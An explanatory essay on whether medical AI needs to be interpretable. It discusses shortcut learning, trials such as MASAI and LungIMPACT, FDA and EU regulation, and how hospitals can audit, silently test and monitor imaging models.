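Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. A developer who chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk, and London wants evidence that some other benefit makes up for this. Without it, he wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes this passage to dispute it.

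Other critics object to current explanation methods, not to understanding itself. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that these methods are unlikely to help doctors decide about individual patients. They consider rigorous internal and external testing a more direct way to reach the same goals, and they warn against making explainability a condition for clinical use. But Ghassemi recommended explanations for auditing models in a 2020 talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

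In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) warn of "ersatz understanding". Many explanation methods fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of the first, so a doctor who finds the explanation convincing has understood the simpler model rather than the original. If the two models agree for 95% of patients, then for the other 5% the simpler model gives reasons for an answer that the original didn't produce. Even where they agree, they may have used different cues.

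The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shares this objection but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues for models that people can read directly, and says developers should use a black box for important decisions only after showing that no readable model is as accurate. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) also favors models that are readable by design. He thinks opacity matters because it can keep a model from working in new settings and doctors from using it well.

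### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from patient records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predict which patients with pneumonia are likely to die, so that a hospital can admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In the data, patients with asthma died less often than other patients because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them more intensive care.

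A model trained on such data learns that asthma lowers the risk, and this improves its score on an ordinary test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. The asthmatics in the test set also received intensive care, so 5% is the accurate prediction for them. The average cross-entropy penalty per asthmatic is 0.199 for a prediction of 5% and 0.292 for a prediction of 20%, so the model that gives the hospital the warning it needs scores worse. The same mistake would probably improve the score on an external test too, because doctors elsewhere also take special care of asthmatics.

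Caruana and colleagues used a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each item in the patient's record. In simplified form:

log odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

With the invented death rates, asthma would contribute about −0.75, which roughly halves the odds of death. A doctor who sees that number can ask why it is negative, and the developer can then change it. The number describes the data correctly, so someone has to know how hospitals treat asthma to see that anything is wrong.

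A trial might not have caught the mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 patients receive the usual care and another 10,000 receive care guided by the model, which sends asthmatics home but improves the care of everyone else.

| | Patients in each group | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Without asthma | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 720 (8%) |
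| Total | 10,000 | 950 | 920 |

The overall result slightly favours the model, although 150 more patients with asthma died. Researchers who counted deaths among asthmatics separately would see the harm, but only after it had happened. The readable model gives them a reason to check asthma before putting anyone at risk.

Medical images are harder to treat this way because a single pixel has no meaning, unlike an entry for asthma in a patient's record. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations but accept this limit. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin and Joanna Radin point to image networks that researchers made more readable without losing much accuracy. Developers would still have to check such networks for shortcuts, because a readable finding such as "lung edge" can depend on a hidden cue.

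For most image models, the nearest equivalent to reading the asthma term is an audit like DeGrave and colleagues' audit of COVID-19 detectors. They concluded in 2021 that explanation should be a prerequisite for clinical use, partly because a model that relies on a shortcut can pass an external test if both hospitals' images contain that shortcut. This is a strong argument against relying on tests with stored images, but a weaker one against a randomised trial, because researchers can follow the patients afterwards and count the disease that everyone missed.

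### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest trial so far, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), included this kind of follow-up. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the first results for the whole group.

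The software Transpara, version 1.7, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were told to read the image before turning on the marks.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
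|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

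The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result narrowly met this criterion, since the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

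The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction without mentioning that chance could easily explain the difference. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

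Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% (p = 0.031), but that figure is less simple than it looks. The trial's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, so apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found after the follow-up ended, or never. The formula counts both kinds as successes, although patients with the first kind get earlier treatment and patients with the second get treatment they didn't need.

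Some of the evidence suggests earlier detection of cancers likely to cause harm. The AI group had 12 more high-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, but no increase in low-grade ones. It also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers, from 67 to 100, was in grade I, the least aggressive grade. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time. The results so far do not include deaths from breast cancer.

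MASAI tested radiologists and software together. The radiologists had instructions to recall women whose mammograms had the highest scores, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. The low number of false alarms therefore depended on radiologists who could overrule the software, and the trial doesn't show what would happen without them.

### Trials in which AI made little difference

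Few other uses of medical imaging AI have evidence this good. *Augmentation or erosion* names breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. A systematic review of AI in radiology, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, included 21 studies. Only one was a randomised trial, and none measured whether patients' health improved.

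In LungIMPACT, a British trial, AI did what its developers intended but patients didn't get a faster diagnosis. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. The software examined X-rays throughout the trial, but it moved abnormal ones to the front of the queue only on randomly chosen days. On those days, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34.

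The faster reports had no clear effect on what happened next. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without it (p = 0.84), and the stage of their cancers didn't differ significantly. The researchers suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff read X-rays immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT scan if necessary. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

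Knowing exactly how the LungIMPACT software reads an X-ray would not have let anyone predict this result, because the main delay came after the reading. In 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the radiologist had called the X-ray normal but the AI had flagged it. The median time to diagnosis for these 53 patients was 106 days. These cases suggest that the software might help more as a second reader than as a way to sort the queue, but the trial didn't test that.

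PROTEUS, another British trial, was less informative. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a review, it randomly assigned 2,341 patients with suspected coronary artery disease to stress echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart under exertion) with or without AI. The main outcome was whether doctors referred the right patients for invasive angiography, a riskier examination of the heart's arteries. The trial missed its target. The AUC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without it, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so AI could have made referrals much better or much worse.

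More trials are starting to measure what happens to patients. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* is the protocol for a trial in which emergency departments and minor injury units in four British hospital trusts will switch a fracture detector on and off in alternate months. The researchers will count unnecessary referrals, repeat visits and similar contacts.

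### When the software, the scanner or the patients change

MASAI tested one version of Transpara on images from one make of mammography machine, and a newer version already exists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that screening had found (93.5% against 87.1%), but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). Under MASAI's rules, the top score decides whether a second radiologist reads the mammogram, so the update would change which women get a second reading. The trial can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

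A new trial for every update isn't practical. MASAI needed about 100,000 participants, and nearly five years passed between the first mammogram and the interval-cancer results. Scanners and patients can also change in that time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography software on live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the software's threshold needed recalibration.

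The results also depend on how a hospital uses the software. Hernström and colleagues compare MASAI with two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised cancer detection by only 4% to 5%. They think the difference may come from the software or from how each programme used it. In MASAI, radiologists knew the risk score while reading the image, but in the other Swedish study they saw the AI's information only when they met to discuss suspicious cases.

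A trial provides little evidence about small groups of patients, even for the version it tested. A group that makes up a tenth of the participants has about a tenth of the interval cancers, so its confidence interval is about 3.2 times (√10) as wide as the overall one on a logarithmic scale. If the ratio in that group were 0.88, as it was overall, the interval would run from about 0.34 to 2.3, so MASAI couldn't rule out that AI doubles the rate of interval cancers in such a group. MASAI can't provide any estimate for ethnic groups, because the researchers had no data on ethnicity.

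Screening with AI may work less well for lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it, although they found more of most other types with AI. The difference may be due to chance, since the ratio of 0.77 has a confidence interval of 0.48 to 1.23. A smaller Spanish study found the same pattern. But Hernström and colleagues cite a study of past mammograms that doesn't support the obvious explanation, that the software gives lobular cancers low scores. Examining how the software responds to known lobular cancers is much quicker than recruiting another 100,000 women, and it could show whether an update makes the problem worse.

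Cinà and colleagues call the choice between trials and explanations a false dichotomy. They accept that explanations can't replace trials, and suggest using explanations to reject implausible models before a trial begins. Explanations could also show which characteristics researchers should balance between the trial's groups. In the asthma example, researchers would learn from the readable model that they should report results for asthmatics separately.

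Understanding can also help a hospital decide which changes call for a new test. If an audit shows that a network responds to the texture a scanner produces, the hospital should test the network before using it on images from a new scanner. If the audit finds no such response, the hospital may still need a new test, since the audit may have missed something. Retraining can change a network's faults without changing its test score, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

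### Is a readable model worth some loss of accuracy?

Rudin questions whether readable models have to be less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues argue that patients may sometimes do better with a readable model even if it is less accurate. The benefit depends on what doctors do with a model's output, and doctors may reject good advice from a system they don't understand.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 patients have a disease. An opaque model finds 900 of them, and doctors find 20% of the 100 it missed, for a total of 920. A readable model finds only 870. To reach the same total, doctors would have to find 50 of the 130 patients it missed, or 38%. Readability would therefore have to nearly double the share of missed patients that doctors find.

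The experiments on explanations give little reason to expect an effect that large, though most tested explanations added to opaque models. Results for readable models are no more encouraging. Ghassemi's talk cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was a black box, perhaps because seeing the formula made them too trusting.

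There is also evidence against the claim that doctors will reject opaque systems. In research that Ghassemi presented, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them about as much. In MASAI, radiologists found more cancers with software that gave scores and marked locations but didn't explain them. In January 2023, Hatherley and colleagues could point to a lack of evidence that even very accurate systems benefited patients, but MASAI has since weakened that argument for mammography.

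Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate but readable model may be better in some cases, and the example shows that this is possible. To show that it happens, researchers would have to compare such a model with a more accurate opaque one in a trial that measures patients' health. That trial would provide the evidence London demands.

### How far does the comparison with drugs go?

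London's comparison with drugs holds on its main point. If a good trial shows that a model saves lives, a hospital that refuses to use it until someone explains it will let patients die. A plausible mechanism also isn't enough, since drugs often fail even when researchers have a good theory of how they should work. Cinà and colleagues cite the notoriously low success rate of drug trials to argue against running trials of many models that nobody understands. But a model that responds only to real signs of disease could also fail, for similar reasons or for reasons outside the model, as in LungIMPACT.

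The comparison with drugs is weaker when a trial's result is applied elsewhere. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital and every year, while a developer can replace a model with a new version overnight. Bodies differ, but a new scanner doesn't change how a drug acts on them, whereas it does change the images a model receives.

Cinà and colleagues point out that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because they need to know how it can fail. Doctors can't fully explain how lithium works, but they know much about using it safely, including that the toxic dose is not far above the effective one and that patients with kidney disease are at greater risk. Ghassemi asks for similar knowledge of when an AI model is likely to be wrong. A pneumothorax detector, for example, might need a warning that it often misses the condition in patients without a chest drain. Developers can base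 that warning on test results for patients with and without drains, even if they can't explain how the network recognises a drain.

Software is also easier to investigate than a drug. A developer can run a model on the same X-ray with and without the drain, and repeat this for thousands of X-rays without putting a patient at risk, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both taking and not taking lithium at once. The long use of aspirin and lithium without a known mechanism is therefore a poor reason to skip such tests on a model.

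## What must be shown before a model is used on patients?

Neither American nor European law explicitly requires a developer to show which cues a medical imaging model relies on. Both require evidence that the model performs well enough for its stated purpose, and some rules call for that evidence in particular groups of patients. A hospital that wants to know which cues a model relies on has to ask the developer or run its own tests.

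### The American routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most imaging AI is in class II and reaches the market through the 510(k) route, by comparison with a product already on the market. A new model can pass this comparison by relying on the same shortcut as the old one. If most patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in the test images already have chest drains, a new pneumothorax detector could match an older one because both respond to the drains.

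For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, a manufacturer can use the De Novo route. If the FDA agrees, it creates a category with "special controls", which are binding conditions for every later device of that type. The FDA set such controls for software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera in December 2023, and wrote them into the federal code on 30 November 2026. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, need premarket approval, usually with clinical studies.

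One set of special controls, for software that moves urgent X-rays and scans up a radiologist's queue (21 CFR 892.2080), comes close to addressing shortcuts. The developer must test enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each. The regulation's examples include groups defined by clinically relevant confounders and by how the image was acquired. An FDA reviewer could use this rule to ask for results on collapsed lungs without drains. But the regulation doesn't list the confounders, and it requires developers to report performance in each group without having to show which cue the model uses.

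American law has a test of whether a doctor can understand the basis of a software recommendation, but it doesn't apply to imaging. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* explains that the FDA uses this test when deciding whether decision-support software is exempt from device regulation. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption. An imaging model therefore needs FDA authorisation, but it can get it even if nobody can tell what its answers are based on.

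### What the FDA recommends

The FDA also publishes guidance, which describes its current thinking but isn't legally enforceable. In June 2024, together with the Canadian and British regulators, it issued *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance. They should also communicate its logic, meaning how it reached a result, when that information is available. A developer can therefore follow the principles without ever investigating which cues a model uses.

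A longer FDA document, proposed in January 2025 and still a draft, gives 67 pages of recommendations on managing AI devices from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says developers should describe the model's architecture, validate it in representative populations, address bias and watch for drift (a change in performance after release). Describing the architecture won't reveal a shortcut, because a network that relies on drains can have the same layers as one that doesn't, but validation in representative populations might, if someone analyzes treated and untreated patients separately.

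*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the draft on the FDA's low-priority B-list, for documents the agency would finish if it had the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA moved the draft to its top list for the next 12 months.

The FDA's final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer submit a plan for certain changes to a model. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

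Such a plan could usefully include a test of cues, because a version that relies on new cues could still pass a check of the overall score alone. The manufacturer could keep a fixed set of X-rays, some showing drains but no collapsed lung and others showing collapsed lungs but no drain, and run every new version on it. Boland and colleagues note that in a 2023 document the FDA already asked how developers would deal with newly discovered sources of bias and tell users about them.

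The FDA has no settled approach to generative models, such as those that write a report from an X-ray. A discussion paper of August 2026 suggests assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. Developers would first test a model's knowledge and safety on benchmarks, then confirm its performance under realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists ways to confirm performance, from tests on stored patient data through "shadow deployment", in which the model runs without affecting care, to randomised trials. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no requirements.

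Because a text-only model can outscore radiologists on questions about chest X-rays, a regulator would have to ask for benchmark scores with the images missing and with the wrong images attached.

### The European rules and their dates

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which means an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation with evidence of safety and performance, and keep collecting evidence after release.

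The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need this outside assessment. Under Article 13, the instructions must help users interpret the output and state the model's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires that the system be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and overrule its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

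None of these three articles requires developers to identify which cues produced the accuracy. Article 10 comes closer, because it requires them to examine their data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. The high share of collapsed-lung X-rays that show chest drains is arguably such a bias. But a developer can examine the data without testing whether the model uses the drains.

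These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also sets a date of 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses. That list includes hiring and credit scoring, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

Many devices may stay outside the Act for years after 2028, because it will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amended Act also lets the European Commission limit duties that overlap with device law, provided patients keep the same protection. A proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the main framework (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) had recommended the postponement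 and wanted to avoid parallel requirements under two laws.

An amendment to the AI Act should make it easier for hospitals to audit models for bias. Under European data protection law, hospitals need a special legal basis to process information such as ethnicity. The Act gave developers of high-risk systems a legal basis for doing so to detect and correct bias, and the European Parliament and Council have extended it to organisations that use those systems. Hospitals can rely on it where the processing is strictly necessary and the required safeguards are in place.

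Great Britain has no device law specifically for AI, but since June 2025 manufacturers have had to meet stricter requirements for collecting safety data on devices in use and reporting serious incidents. British and American regulators were still discussing how to handle generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### What the public can learn about an authorised device

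The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorises, but a hospital can often learn little from it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use images collected earlier. The number of test sites was given for only 41 of the 130 devices, and four of those 41 had been tested at a single site. According to the summaries, manufacturers had considered performance in demographic subgroups for 17 devices.

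A later and larger study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps among 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The summaries for 323 devices (46.7%) didn't give the study design, and those for 660 (95.5%) didn't give patient demographics. Only 53 devices (7.7%) had results from prospective studies.

European documents used to contain even less information, so van Leeuwen and colleagues searched the scientific literature instead. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), they found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 products on the European market.

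These figures measure what manufacturers have made public. The FDA's reviewers see confidential test results that never appear in a summary, so a missing subgroup analysis doesn't prove that nobody did one. A hospital choosing between two products can't use those results, but it can ask each manufacturer for sensitivity in untreated patients and treat a refusal as a reason to test the product more thoroughly.

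Journals use reporting checklists that cover some of this information. CLAIM, for studies of AI in medical imaging, includes an analysis of wrongly classified cases and the methods used to explain the model. TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models, includes performance in key subgroups. DECIDE-AI, for early tests in clinics, lists significant errors and how people used the system. Researchers can satisfy all three without testing whether a cue changes the prediction.

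### Mapping how the model could fail

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) proposed a fuller procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit*. The auditors consider how the model could go wrong in its clinical task, what could cause each error, and what would happen to the patient. They then examine the model's wrong predictions, test its performance on subgroups, and try to make it fail. Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share this work and tell each other what they find.

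The audit begins by listing possible failures before anyone looks at the results. For a collapsed-lung detector, part of the list might look like this:

| Possible failure | Possible cause | Effect on patients | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses untreated patients | Reliance on chest drains | Dangerous delay | Score patients without drains separately |
| Many false alarms on portable X-rays | Reliance on the scanner or the patient's position | Staff begin to ignore alerts | Compare portable and fixed machines |
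| Wrong results from one department | Files stored with black and white reversed | Errors for everyone scanned there | Run files from every machine |

Engineers usually rank such failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to notice they are. Reliance on drains ranks high on all three.

Next, the auditors measure the model's performance in each listed group and review its errors to find groups they hadn't thought of. The group that matters most may be small. A large archive can supply more cases, but someone has to check whether each X-ray was taken before or after treatment.

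*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) shows why a good external AUC isn't enough. The model was developed to detect hip fractures using images from an Adelaide hospital. It had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and reached 0.980 on images from an American hospital. But the threshold chosen in Adelaide gave a clearly different balance of missed fractures and false alarms on the American images. The model also made more errors on bones that were abnormal for another reason, such as deformation from Paget's disease. A hospital could reset the threshold and warn its doctors about abnormal bones, but only because the team had looked for these problems.

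### Testing the suspected cues

If the scores in a subgroup suggest a shortcut, the auditors edit the suspected cue in the images and count how many diagnoses change, with random edits as a control.

The list of cues should come from people who know how the hospital produces its images, including radiographers. It might include heart monitor cables as well as drains, markers and scanners. Boland and colleagues cite evidence that networks can use these cables to predict atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. They also warn that hospitals record and label such details inconsistently, so tracking every possible cue is impractical.

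Good test results show only that the model passed the tests someone thought of, so the hospital also needs a test that doesn't depend on listing possible problems in advance.

### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model analyses new patients' images as they arrive, but doctors don't see its output, so it doesn't affect anyone's care. Staff later compare the predictions with the diagnoses. This tests the model with the hospital's current scanners, file formats and patients.

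*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, tested a model that uses ultrasound to predict whether a blockage is causing a baby's kidney to swell. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing.

The team found that the babies' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed since the development data were collected. After correcting for these changes, the team measured an AUC between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The failure harmed no one, because no doctor had acted on the predictions. But this was one model in one hospital, so the size of the drop isn't a guide to what others should expect.

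Doctors don't see the model's output in a silent trial, so measuring how they respond to it requires a study in which they do. Any local test of a collapsed-lung detector, including a silent trial, should count only X-rays taken before treatment, and staff should check later scans and records for missed cases.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The hospital should set its stopping rules before the trial begins. Otherwise, staff who have spent months installing a product may find reasons to accept a poor result.

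Suppose a hospital would accept a sensitivity of 90% in untreated patients and considers 75% unsafe. It plans to test the model on 60 untreated patients who have the disease and reject it if it misses 11 or more. The number of misses follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chance of rejecting a model whose sensitivity is 90% and the chance of accepting one whose sensitivity is 75%.

| Untreated patients | Reject if the model misses | Chance of rejecting a model with 90% sensitivity | Chance of accepting a model with 75% sensitivity |
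|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 or more | 3% | 9% |
| 20 | 4 or more | 13% | 23% |

If a hospital tested a model on only 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, it would accept an unsafe model almost a quarter of the time. If one X-ray in 200 shows the condition, finding 60 such patients would take about 12,000 X-rays. A small hospital would need to combine its results with those of other hospitals that use the same version of the model and similar scanners.

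Some problems should stop the trial at once, such as the model giving meaningless results for a whole department's files. The rules should also name someone with the authority to switch the model off, during the trial and afterwards.

### Watching the model after release

Monitoring sensitivity takes a long time, because missed disease is rare and often discovered late. In a hospital that takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month, about ten would show an untreated collapsed lung. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 75%, the average number of misses would rise from 1 to 2.5 a month, which staff could easily attribute to chance.

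The share of images that the model flags shows a change sooner. Suppose the model normally flags 5% of the 2,000 images each month, or 100. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 10 (√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 9.7). If a new scanner raised it to 160, staff would know within weeks that something had changed. They would then have to examine a sample of the flagged images to find out whether the model had become worse or the patients had become sicker.

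This check can miss a shortcut that has been there from the start, because nothing changes. To catch one, the hospital has to regularly review missed cases together and look for what they have in common. It should also rerun the tests of suspected cues whenever the software or equipment changes.

In a discussion paper, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before generative devices are released and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That approach is reasonable for errors that users notice quickly but poor for shortcuts, which need slow, deliberate reviews and are the errors monitoring is least likely to find.

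### Cost, secrecy and delay

An audit needs radiologists, statisticians and technical staff, and many hospitals have few to spare. One solution is to divide the work. A developer can test the common cues once and publish the results for every customer, so that each hospital needs to test only what differs locally, such as its markers, machines and patients. Hospitals with the same product can also pool their missed cases, which they would need to do anyway because each would have too few on its own.

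Most of the tests in an audit don't require access to trade secrets, which developers may object to exposing. A hospital can change an image, run it through the software and record the output without seeing the weights or the training data. It needs the numerical score, not just an alert, as well as permission to run altered images and a contract that lets it share its findings. Only methods that read a network's internal values require access to the model itself, and an independent auditor could use those under a confidentiality agreement.

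The most serious objection is that patients can be harmed by waiting for a good model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could hold back useful tools and discourage investment. In MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 70 fewer cancers during a six-month delay, though some of those cancers would never have caused harm.

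But few imaging models have evidence like MASAI's, and without it nobody knows whether waiting harms patients. If a product has done well in a large trial, a hospital could reasonably run just a short silent trial to check that it works on local machines. It could reserve a full audit for products whose only evidence is a retrospective test. Staff can do much of that audit on stored images while the software is being installed, which adds little or no delay.
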